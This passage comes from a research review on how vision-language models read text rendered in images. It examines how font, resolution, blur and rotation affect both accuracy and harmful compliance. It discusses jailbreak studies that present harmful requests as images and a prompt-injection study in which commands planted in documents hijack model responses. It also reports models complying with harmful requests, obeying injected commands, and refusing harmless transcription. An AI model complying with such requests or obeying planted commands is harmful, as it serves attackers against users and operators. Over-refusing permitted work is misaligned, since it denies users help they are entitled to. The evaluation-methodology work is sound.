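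Each model transcribed the images in a separate request. The main results include only the questions in which the model copied every letter and digit correctly. The prompts in all three formats included an instruction to think step by step.

The researchers' main measure is a consistency rate:

consistency rate = questions with the same answer in all three formats ÷ all questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer three times counts as consistent. A second measure, the failure rate, looks only at questions that the model is able to solve:

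failure rate = questions solved in some formats but not in all ÷ questions solved in at least one format

If a model solves 80 questions in at least one format and 72 of them in all three, its failure rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%.

| Model | Consistency rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% |
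| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% |

Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another. It had transcribed all of these questions perfectly, so simple misreading probably doesn't explain the failures. Some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but GPT-5-mini does not offer that setting.

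Most models did better when questions were given as typed text than as images. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% with typed text and 77.0% with images, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1% and 85.1%. InternVL3-14B's two scores were almost equal.

Models may have seen the typed exam questions during training, which would give typed text an unfair advantage. The new puzzles rule this out, and Gemma 3 12B still scored higher on them with typed text (84.0%) than with images (76.0%). Phi-4, however, did slightly better with images.

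van Sprang and colleagues also compared the internal representations of typed and pictured words in the open models. Models in which the two were more alike tended to have higher consistency rates. This is a correlation, so it does not show that bringing the representations closer together would make a model more consistent.

### Ten images of each question

A second benchmark, REST+, varies the appearance of the text by showing each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten different images. Nine of them combine three fonts (DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font) with three resolutions (50, 100 and 200 dots per inch, or DPI). The tenth is in color, at 200 DPI in DejaVu Sans. The researchers checked that people could read all three fonts at 50 DPI.

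Models were less consistent when given more versions of the same question. On MMLU questions, GPT-5-mini's consistency rate was 85.8% in REST and 67.6% in REST+. Part of this drop arises simply because up to eleven answers have to agree in REST+, rather than three.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how much a low resolution can affect reading:

| Resolution | Perfect transcriptions | Correct answers, all images | Correct answers, perfectly transcribed images only |
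|---|---|---|---|
| 200 DPI | 94.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| 100 DPI | 92.2% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| 50 DPI | 57.4% | 73.4% | 82.1% |

The model's accuracy was about 10 points lower at 50 DPI than at 200 DPI. Among perfectly transcribed images, the difference was only 1.5 points, so misreading probably caused most of the loss. This comparison is imperfect because the questions the model misread may also have been harder to answer.

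GPT-5-mini shows a different pattern. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% at 200 DPI to 83.1% at 50 DPI. Counting only the images it transcribed perfectly raised the 50 DPI figure to just 84.0%, so low resolution can apparently affect the answer even when the model copies every letter correctly.

At 50 DPI, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 73% of the questions correctly but transcribed only 57% perfectly. A transcription with one wrong letter counts as a failure even if the model understood the question, and lucky guesses can raise the multiple-choice score. A safety test that excluded every imperfect transcription would discard many requests that the model had understood.

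Surprisingly, every model in REST+ did better with at least one text color than with black at the same resolution. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for instance, scored 86.8% with red text and 81.9% with black. However, REST+ rotated through six colors, so each appeared on only about 180 questions, and those questions differed from color to color. With so few questions, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, especially if one picks the best of six colors. Printing the same questions in every color would test this.

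### Reading the words and working out the answer

Sun and colleagues tried to find out why models do worse with images. They tested seven models on seven sets of questions in five input modes. Three of these were typed text, an image alone, and an image with typed instructions. The other two used OCR, with the VLM itself as the OCR program:

- In the one-pass mode, a single request tells the model to extract the text from the image and then solve the problem.
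- In the two-pass mode, the first request asks only for the text. The researchers then send this transcription back to the model as a new, typed question.

If a model fails with the image but succeeds in two passes, it could read the problem. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Typed text | Image alone | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
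| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 0% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest case. It solved only 31% of the problems from the image but 95% from its own transcription, slightly more than from the original typed text, so poor reading cannot explain the gap.

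Some of the other figures reflect the prompts more than the models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored zero in the one-pass mode, but it scored 93.4% when van Sprang and colleagues told it to transcribe first and then solve similar math problems. The zero therefore more likely comes from the wording of the request or the answer format than from a general inability to do both tasks at once. Likewise, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 19.5% of the typed problems here, where Sun and colleagues' prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but 84.4% of the typed problems in REST, where the prompt did.

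Two passes did not help every model. GPT-5.2 scored 28 points lower with two passes than with the image alone. On programming problems, three models scored zero after two passes, and the researchers suspect that the transcriptions lost the indentation that Python code needs. Developers can also use two-pass reading for safety by checking the transcription before the model answers.

The researchers also compared transcription errors with task accuracy. More errors were weakly associated with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.238 for word errors and −0.279 for character errors. Word errors account for about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

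Misreading may still be harmful despite this number. Each data point is one model's overall result on one set of questions, so the correlation mixes easy tests with hard ones and weak models with strong ones. It cannot show whether a model that misreads a particular question is more likely to get it wrong. An error in an important character, such as a minus sign, may also matter more than several errors elsewhere.

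### Shorter answers

Sun and colleagues mainly blame the short answers mentioned earlier, in which models skip the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters for typed text and 32 for images, and Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23.

In one example, a hiker wants to average 4 miles per hour on a 12-mile trail and has walked 6 miles in the first two hours. Qwen3-VL-8B worked out from the typed question that one hour and 6 miles remained, and answered 6 miles per hour. It wrote only "12" when given the question as an image.

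The researchers sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of the errors with typed text and 16.7% with images, while the shares for wrong facts and faulty logic hardly changed. This fits the idea that models skipped the working. But the sorting instructions had no category for misread characters, and they described the closest one, misreading the question, as "rarely used". If a model read a 3 as an 8 and then calculated correctly, the mistake could have been counted as a calculation error.

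Stronger evidence comes from the remedy, which the researchers call self-distillation. It works as follows:

1. The model solves typed problems and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep the solutions with correct answers.
3. They pair each solution with an image of the same problem.
4. They train the model to produce that solution when it sees the image.

After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7% of the GSM8K problems from images, up from 30.7%. The training changed the language model but not the vision encoder, so the visual tokens must already have contained enough information to solve most of the problems. Training on math problems also improved InternVL3-8B's performance in other subjects, raising its score on MMLU questions in images from 33.9% to 68.0%.

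Short answers may not cause the whole gap. Training only the vision encoder also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score substantially, to 85.3%. Sun and colleagues say their experiments do not fully separate shorter reasoning from other causes.

The gap also depends on the kind of image. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.3% from the typed text and 70.8% from pictures of the pages. The researchers think models have seen many real documents like these in training, but few plain white canvases with a question on them. Safety tests often use plain canvases, so their results may not apply to photographed letters or screenshots.

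If models reason less about questions in images, they might also reason less about whether a request in an image is harmful, which could cause safeguards to fail. This is only a hypothesis, because Sun et al. and van Sprang et al. used harmless questions and did not measure refusals. The effect on safety could also be small, since a model may not need much reasoning to recognize an obviously harmful request.

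### Does the font matter?

The two studies disagree about fonts. Sun and colleagues found the effect of up to 47 points, mentioned earlier, by comparing their default font with inverted colors, the monospaced font DejaVu Sans Mono, and Priestacy, a font that imitates handwriting. Inverted colors and the monospaced font did little damage, so the large effect came from Priestacy. In REST+, the font made almost no difference. For 12 of the 15 models, accuracy varied by 2 points or less between DejaVu Sans, Courier New and the cursive font.

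Sun and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest that it arises because they measured accuracy, while REST+ measures consistency. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because van Sprang and colleagues also report accuracy for each font, and the 2-point figure comes from those results.

Another possible reason is that the main results of REST+ leave out misread images. If a font is hard to read, this removes exactly the cases in which it did harm. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 show that this can happen:

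| Images counted | DejaVu Sans | Courier New | Cursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly transcribed only | 84.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| All | 82.7% | 76.3% | 82.2% |

The model scored 6.4 points lower with Courier New than with DejaVu Sans when all images were included, but only 1.1 points lower when misread images were left out. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble reading the monospaced font. The even spacing may not be the cause, though, since the monospaced font in the other study did little harm. Courier New also has very thin strokes, which could fade at low resolution.

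Still, 6.4 points was the largest font effect for any of the 15 models, even with all images included. Leaving out misread images hides part of the font effect in REST+, but it can't account for a difference of 47 points.

The choice of fonts is a better explanation. The cursive font in REST+ was evidently easy to read, since with all images included, no model scored more than about 2 points lower with it than with DejaVu Sans. The two studies also agree that ordinary printed fonts make little difference in most cases. They disagree only if one treats the cursive font and Priestacy as the same kind of lettering.

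Differences in method probably widened the gap. The 47-point figure is the maximum over many combinations of models and tasks, whereas 2 points is typical of REST+. REST+ uses only multiple-choice questions, so even a model that can't read anything gets some right by guessing. It also asks for step-by-step reasoning, which may prevent some of the very short answers that lowered scores in the other study.

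Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Testing these two models with both the cursive font and Priestacy, using the same questions and prompts, would show how much of the disagreement is due to the fonts. It would not show how well models read real handwriting, where the same letter usually looks different each time.

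## How to tell a reading failure from a safeguard failure

The reading tests above used harmless questions. When requests are harmful, blur can lower the number of harmful answers because the model reads fewer of the requests, or because it refuses more of those it reads. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs to record what the model read and how it responded for each image.

### Splitting the harmful compliance rate

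The formula in the first section assumed that a model never gives harmful help with a request it can't read. The full version drops that assumption:

P(harmful compliance) = P(read) × P(comply given read) + P(not read) × P(comply given not read)

P stands for probability, which a test estimates as a share of images.

P(read) is the share of images whose text the model recovers. Researchers usually estimate it from separate transcriptions.

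P(comply given read) is the share of correctly read requests that the model helps with, so it measures the safeguard. To estimate it, a researcher has to match each response to the transcription of the same image.

P(comply given not read) is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to an image it did not read. It may be close to zero, but a model can guess the request from a few words in the image or from the typed instruction that comes with it.

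The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher shows a model 100 harmful requests as clean images and again as blurred ones.

| Invented example | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Images the model reads | 95 | 25 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 12 |
| Compliance among images read, if all harmful answers come from them | 40 ÷ 95 = 42% | 12 ÷ 25 = 48% |

Poorer reading accounts for the entire fall in the harmful compliance rate from 40% to 12%, so the model only looks safer with blurred images. If blur had affected only reading, the model would still have complied with 42% of the requests it read, giving 10 or 11 harmful answers from the 25 readable images. It actually complied slightly more often than that.

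This conclusion depends on the assumption in the last row. If 4 of the 12 harmful answers came from images the model did not read, compliance among the readable images would be 8 ÷ 25, or 32%, and the safeguard would seem to work better on blurred text. The sample is also small. Even if the assumption holds, the 95% confidence interval for the 48% runs from about 30% to 66%, so the rise from 42% could easily be due to chance.

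Many studies report only averages for reading and compliance. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han et al., 2026) measured both for 770 requests at nine resolutions. At the lowest resolutions, both were close to zero, so the models were safe only because they could not read. At intermediate resolutions, harmful compliance rose even though most models still copied most of the text correctly. Poor reading probably doesn't explain that rise, but we can't tell from averages whether a model had read the specific requests it helped with.

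Averages can still set a minimum for how many harmful answers come from images the model read. If a model reads 80 of 100 images and gives 45 harmful answers, at most 20 of those answers can come from unread images, so at least 25 come from images it read. In the blurred condition of the invented example, all 12 harmful answers could come from the 75 unread images, so the minimum is zero.

### Controls

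Each control changes one part of the test and keeps the rest as similar as possible.

| Control | What changes | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcription | The task is to copy the text | Whether the model can read the image |
| Same request, typed | The words arrive as characters | How the model responds when reading is not a problem |
| Harmless twin | The meaning changes, but not the font, length or damage | Whether the rendering alone causes errors or refusals |
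| Blank image | The request is typed, with an empty picture attached | Whether attaching any image changes the response |
| Human reading | People read the same image | Whether the words are still legible |

A separate task can also test understanding. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked six video models to label and summarize harmful videos. Label accuracy averaged 91%, and the weakest model reached 81%, but the models gave harmful answers 48% of the time in one condition of the safety test. InternVL3.5-8B had the most accurate labels and still gave harmful answers in 49% of cases, so poor understanding was probably not the main cause. The same design also works for images of text.

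The typed request provides a baseline for the safeguard. If a model refuses the typed request but helps when the same request appears in an image it transcribes correctly, the safeguard failed on the image. If it helps with both, the weakness is not specific to images. Balakrishnan and colleagues included a typed baseline, but they used the rise in harmful compliance to infer the size at which reliable reading starts, so that estimate is not independent evidence that poor reading caused the low compliance at smaller sizes.

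A researcher can also extract the text with OCR and give the model the transcript as typed text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, a study of prompt injection, where someone plants commands in a document to take control of a model's response. The planted commands were harmless, such as to add a marker after the answer, but the models were told to treat the document as untrusted.

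Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 71.0% of the commands in 89 documents when given the original typed text, 41.8% when given OCR transcripts, and 1.1% when given images of the pages. The transcripts contained errors, but the model still obeyed many of their commands, so illegible print cannot explain most of the gap between typed text and images.

In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the pages the same and had the user either prohibit or permit the planted operation. When the user permitted it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out every command from the images, so it must have been able to read the commands it mostly ignored when the user prohibited the operation.

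The harmless twin plays a similar role in tests of refusal. For the homework assistant that must not solve quiz questions, the twin would be a practice question of similar length, with the same font and blur. If the assistant solves the practice question but declines the quiz question, it can probably read text at that level of blur. If it misreads both, the blur is the likely cause. If it refuses both, something about the image may be triggering unnecessary refusals.

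Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano copied only 37% to 54% of the planted commands from page images, depending on the type of command. It copied neutral passages accurately, so the pages were probably legible to the model.

A blank image is needed as a control because attaching a picture can by itself change whether a model refuses, as Zhang and colleagues found in their study of blank canvases. Without it, an experimenter could attribute the effect of the attachment to the words in the image.

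*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models at reading 1,076 images from a real moderation system, mostly profile photos with words hidden in their coarse shapes. Six people transcribed all the images and scored 98.6 out of 100 on a measure of text similarity. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 8.3 and 24.4, and sometimes reported that an image contained no text. If a moderation model approves such an image, the cause is probably a reading failure.

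An OCR program can't replace the model's own transcription. Song and colleagues ran one on degraded images as an outside check, and it copied 68% of the characters correctly. Nine of the ten models they tested copied more than 84% at the resolution where each gave the most harmful answers, so relying on the OCR program would have understated how well those models could read.

### Comparing the same images

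The 25 blurred images that the model reads in the invented example are not a random sample of the original 100. They are probably the easier ones, with short sentences or common words. If the model also complies with such requests more often, comparing these 25 images with all 95 clean ones is misleading.

The solution is to compare responses to the same images. Suppose the model also read all 25 of these images when they were clean, and gave these invented results:

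| | Harmful answer when blurred | No harmful answer when blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer when clean | 10 | 5 |
| No harmful answer when clean | 2 | 8 |

On these images, compliance falls from 15 of 25 (60%) to 12 of 25 (48%). Compliance appeared to rise from 42% to 48% in the earlier comparison because that comparison mixed the effect of blur with a change in which requests the model could read.

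McNemar's test checks whether such a change could be due to chance. It leaves out the 18 images whose outcome stayed the same and compares the other seven, of which five changed in one direction and two in the other. If blur had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. These results are therefore no evidence that blur changed the safeguard.

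For larger samples, the test uses the formula

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction. Across all 100 images in the example, 30 responses change from harmful to not harmful and 2 change the other way. The result is 28² ÷ 32 = 24.5, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. The total number of harmful answers clearly fell, but this test can't say whether reading or the safeguard caused the fall.

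Studies that compare many fonts, models and levels of damage run many statistical tests, and some will look significant by chance. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues made 54 paired comparisons per model and applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance. The smallest of the 54 p-values then has to be below 0.05 ÷ 54, or about 0.0009.

In their transcription study, Lee and colleagues similarly compared each system's overall error rates only on documents it had processed successfully in every condition. Van Sprang and colleagues also left misread questions out of their main results. However, results from material that stays readable may not hold for harder images.

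### Models that refuse to transcribe

As in the CAPTCHA tests, a refusal can look like an inability to read. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked four open models what text an image contained, using both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 read the words accurately, while LLaVA-1.5 could not. Llama 3.2 Vision consistently refused, with replies about not revealing personal identity, although the image contained no personal information.

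The models then received harmful requests from four datasets, and GPT-4o-mini sorted their responses. The table shows the results for FigStep, a dataset that presents requests as text in images. A partial refusal withholds some information but provides the rest, and "did not follow" covers irrelevant or confused answers.

| Model | Refusal | Partial refusal | Did not follow the instruction | Harmful compliance |
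|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 52% | 24% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10% | 2% | 84% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 30% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 22% | 0% | 60% |

Some earlier studies counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. By that rule, Llama's harmful compliance rate on FigStep would be 88% instead of 4%.

Even with the separate category, Llama's refusals are hard to distinguish from its misunderstandings. Across the four datasets, 76% of its responses were labeled "did not follow", often because it mistook a request for a question about identity and gave a generic refusal. The judge was also told to choose "did not follow" whenever a response fit several categories. The 76% therefore includes both refusals and misunderstandings, and Llama's low compliance rate is not a measure of how well it recognizes harmful requests.

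Qwen2.5-VL read the words accurately and had the highest harmful compliance rate, so accurate reading did not make it safe. These compliance rates may be somewhat too high, because FigStep includes requests for legal, financial and medical advice that many people would consider harmless. Ren and colleagues found lower compliance without those requests.

A model's instructions can also hide what it is able to see. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found that models given a safety-focused instruction often declined to answer questions about an image that they answered correctly under the default instruction. Running the transcription test with the default instruction may reveal an ability to read that the safety instruction hides.

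Even a model's statement that an image is too hard to read is weak evidence of a reading failure. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) describes models that produced long explanations of why they could not transcribe an image, sometimes when the letters were perfectly readable but did not form real words. The paper classifies these responses as "task failure", separate from misreading. The models could transcribe some of the same images when the prompt contained different examples.

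*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those that cite a lack of ability and those that cite a rule. This helps sort responses, but the stated reason may not be the real one. According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share much of their internal representation, although they differ in the final layers.

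*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts refused transcriptions as failures, while *Render Before Reading* (2026) leaves them out of its accuracy figures. The first method measures the share of all images that the model transcribes correctly, and the second measures the share of attempted transcriptions that are correct. Neither shows how many images the model can read, because the model may have read some of those it refused to transcribe.

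When a model refuses to transcribe a page image, testing it on the same text in typed form helps to explain the refusal. In *Render Before Reading*, the same models also had to repeat the text of each page from a typed copy. If a model refuses to repeat the typed text too, the image is probably not the reason.

Models can also fail a transcription test by obeying the text. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B typed commands to replace its answer and asked it to copy them. In 89 of 90 cases, it followed the command instead of copying it. The words were typed, so illegibility could not have caused the low transcription score.

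### Acting on partial reading

The formula counts each image as either read or unread, but a model may recover only some of the words. LLaVA-1.5 could not copy text from images, yet it complied with 48% of the requests in FigStep. Ren and colleagues matched its visual tokens for one image to the closest words in its vocabulary and found several words related to the request. This suggests that some of the meaning reached the language model, but does not prove that the model used those words in its answer.

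Correcting the errors in the commands in Liu and colleagues' OCR transcripts made Qwen3-VL-8B carry them out exactly as written 14.4 percentage points more often. It attempted them only 3.3 points more often, a difference that could be chance. The errors mostly affected how precisely the model carried out a command and had little effect on whether it tried.

A researcher can deal with this by using several definitions of "read", such as a perfect transcription, 90% of the characters, or all the important words. *Render Before Reading* reports accuracy on critical words separately. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 mini left a zero out of a bank account number, a one-character error that would spoil a payment. If compliance on the images counted as read rises under one definition and falls under another, the researcher can't tell from the data whether the safeguard changed.

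### Mistakes in judging the response

A judge with only two labels, refusal and compliance, cannot correctly label a confused answer. *V-DEAL* used a judge with a third category for harmless responses that were not refusals. In the condition where 48% of responses were harmful, 14% were refusals, so about 37% fell into this third category. Counting these as refusals would have made the models seem much more cautious.

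The same error could reverse the conclusion drawn from the invented example. Of the 100 blurred images, 88 receive no harmful answer. If the judge counts all of these as refusals, the refusal rate appears to rise from 60% to 88%. But the model could not read 75 of the images. If all 12 harmful answers came from the 25 it did read, it refused at most 13 of those.

Judges also make the opposite mistake. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model judged an off-topic reply to be a successful attack. In another example, a program that searched for standard refusal phrases missed a clear refusal that was worded differently.

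Agreement between judges does not rule out these problems. Song and colleagues used three language models as judges, which agreed on 95.9% of the responses, and human experts decided the rest. The researchers also checked 200 of the unanimous decisions and agreed with all of them. However, the judges only had to decide whether a response was unsafe, so we can't tell from their agreement how many of the safe responses were refusals and how many were misunderstandings.

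## Controlled experiments on font size, rotation, blur and noise with harmful requests

*Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026) varies letter size and image damage while keeping the harmful requests the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco gave 1,000 requests to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Each model received every request as typed text, as an image in twelve font sizes, and as a 20-pixel image with various kinds of damage. Each image came with a neutral typed prompt to follow the instructions in it.

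The requests came from *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a safety benchmark for language models. About 40% concerned toxic or biased content and 25% malicious use, and the rest covered misinformation and other harms. All were worded to make models less likely to refuse. For at least some, the benchmark kept only versions that had already succeeded against a text-only model, so models probably comply with the typed requests more often than they would with plainly worded ones.

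GPT-4o judged the answers. It counted an answer as compliance if any of the information was useful for the harmful purpose, even if the answer also contained warnings. All other answers went into a single category, which mixes refusals with misreadings.

### Letter size

The table shows the harmful compliance rate for six of the twelve sizes and for typed text.

| Text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
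|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Compliance rose steeply up to a font size of about 10 pixels and then leveled off. Capitals are about 5.6 pixels tall in an 8-pixel font and about 7 in a 10-pixel font. Other models in Vohra and Xu's eye exam could read half the random codes at 6 pixels or less, so compliance rises at roughly the size where reading becomes reliable.

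Differences between the larger font sizes mean little. The researchers measured undamaged 20-pixel text twice, once for each part of the study, and Qwen3-VL's rate was 48.2% and then 43.4%. That gap is larger than most of the differences among sizes from 10 to 28 pixels.

Claude may be an exception. Its rate peaked at 10 pixels and averaged 17.8% at the nine larger sizes. The peak could be chance, since 10 pixels stands out only as the highest of twelve results, or Claude's safeguards may work slightly worse on text that is just large enough to read.

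### Typed and rendered requests

GPT-4o's rate was 35.6% with typed requests and at most 7.7% at any of the twelve font sizes. Claude's rate also fell by more than half. Mistral's fell by about 10 points at its best size, and Qwen3-VL's hardly changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that rendering acts as an implicit defense for GPT-4o and Claude.

Misreading is unlikely to explain the gap at 28 pixels, where the print is large and clear. Attaching any image, even a blank one, can make a model refuse more, and the study did not include a blank-image control. Wording designed to weaken refusals of typed text might also lose its effect when it appears in an image.

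The results for different groups of requests support this last possibility. In one group of 229 similarly worded requests, GPT-4o helped with 76.4% when they were typed and 4.9% when they were rendered. This group made up less than a quarter of all requests but produced about half of GPT-4o's harmful answers to typed text. Qwen3-VL helped with 71.6% of the same requests when they were typed and 72.9% when they were rendered.

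Another group, with 125 requests, accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-4o's harmful answers to images, so a different mix of requests could have made the gap much wider or narrower.

### What the fall at 6 pixels implies about reading

The decomposition of the harmful compliance rate gives a rough estimate of how many 6-pixel requests each model read. Suppose a model reads every 20-pixel request, complies equally often with the requests it reads at both sizes, and gives no harmful answers to images it can't read. Then

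share read at 6 pixels = compliance rate at 6 pixels ÷ compliance rate at 20 pixels

The same calculation works for 8 pixels.

| Model | Implied share read at 6 pixels | Implied share read at 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 ÷ 7.7 = 4% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 ÷ 16.4 = 7% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0 ÷ 73.8 = 20% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 ÷ 48.2 = 50% | 85% |

These figures don't show how many of the requests a model could read. Claude helped with 1.2% of them, which would happen if it could read only 7% and helped with 16.4% of those. It would also happen if Claude could read half but had become much more cautious, helping with only 2.4% of those.

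Distinguishing these two cases would require transcriptions of the same images, which the paper does not report. Its appendix describes only the judge. GPT-4o's estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on three harmful answers. Chance variation in that count alone would allow an implied share between about 1% and 11%.

### Blur, noise and rotation

The researchers applied nine kinds of damage or recoloring to 20-pixel text. The table leaves out only the gray background.

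| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Inverted colors | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
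| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Heavy blur had the largest effect on three of the four models and lowered Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7%. Noise changed each model's rate by at most 2 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues also found that blur did far more damage than noise when the questions were harmless.

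The width of the letters explains why the two strengths of blur have such different effects. The study used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This spreads a thin line over a width of about 2.4σ, where σ is the strength of the blur. That is about 5 pixels for moderate blur (σ = 2) and about 12 for heavy blur (σ = 5). An average letter in a 20-pixel font is about 10 pixels wide, so heavy blur makes neighboring letters run together.

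Types of image degradation that have little effect alone can have a larger effect together. Noise, low contrast and moderate blur each changed Mistral's rate by no more than about 1 point, but an image combining noise, low contrast and blur lowered it by 30 points. The combined image probably used moderate blur, because it lowered the rate less than heavy blur alone did. Low contrast may increase the effect of noise because it makes the letters fainter while the noise stays as strong.

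GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.0% to 8.1% with the gray background. The change is probably due to chance, since GPT-4o's two results for undamaged 20-pixel text differed by 1.7 points. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the gray background may have increased the contrast of the text, but black letters stand out less on gray than on white.

A 30-degree rotation reduced Claude's rate from 18.0% to 8.3%, a relative fall of 54%, compared with 49% for Mistral and 43% for Qwen3-VL. Claude's fall looks small only in percentage points, because its rate was low to begin with. The researchers describe GPT-4o and Claude as less affected by rotation than the other two models, but this is true only of GPT-4o. In a blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues correctly state that this rotation roughly halved the rates of Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL.

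Rotating an image by 30 degrees can also cut off words near the corners, unless the program enlarges the canvas. The paper does not report whether the researchers enlarged it. If some words were cut off, part of the effect came from the missing text rather than the angle of the letters.

A small follow-up in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) gives some direct evidence about why the damaged requests failed. It examined 50 requests for each kind of damage. GPT-4o and Claude had both helped with these requests as typed text, but not as damaged images. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o said it could not read 35 of the 50 and refused 10. With text rotated by 90 degrees, it called 12 unreadable and refused 28. Claude gave an empty response to 39 of the heavily blurred images.

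Small print and heavy blur seem to have caused mainly reading failures, while rotation left many requests legible enough for GPT-4o to refuse. The counts do not generalize to all 1,000 requests because Balakrishnan and Mendapara favored requests that had worked well as clean 20-pixel images, which probably reduced the number of refusals. They interpret Claude's empty responses as an inability to process the image, but empty responses alone do not establish the cause.

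### Embedding distance as a predictor

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict compliance without running the VLM. They used multimodal embedding models, which turn texts and images into vectors so that inputs with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each request, they scaled the vectors of the image and its correct text to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

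*d* = ‖image vector − text vector‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With the embedding model JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, it fell from 0.976 at 6 pixels to 0.739 at 26 pixels.

The researchers then compared the average distance at each font size with the compliance rate at that size. The correlation was between −0.71 and −0.93 for every pairing of an embedding model with a VLM, so compliance tended to be higher at font sizes where the distance was smaller.

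However, each correlation is based on only twelve points, and the 6-pixel point lies far from the others. The table shows how excluding the smallest font sizes affects the published averages.

| Embedding model and VLM | All 12 sizes | Without 6 pixels | 10 pixels and larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JinaCLIP, GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.60 | +0.21 |
| JinaCLIP, Claude | −0.73 | −0.42 | +0.80 |
| JinaCLIP, Mistral | −0.71 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
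| JinaCLIP, Qwen3-VL | −0.80 | −0.71 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, GPT-4o | −0.84 | −0.37 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Claude | −0.81 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
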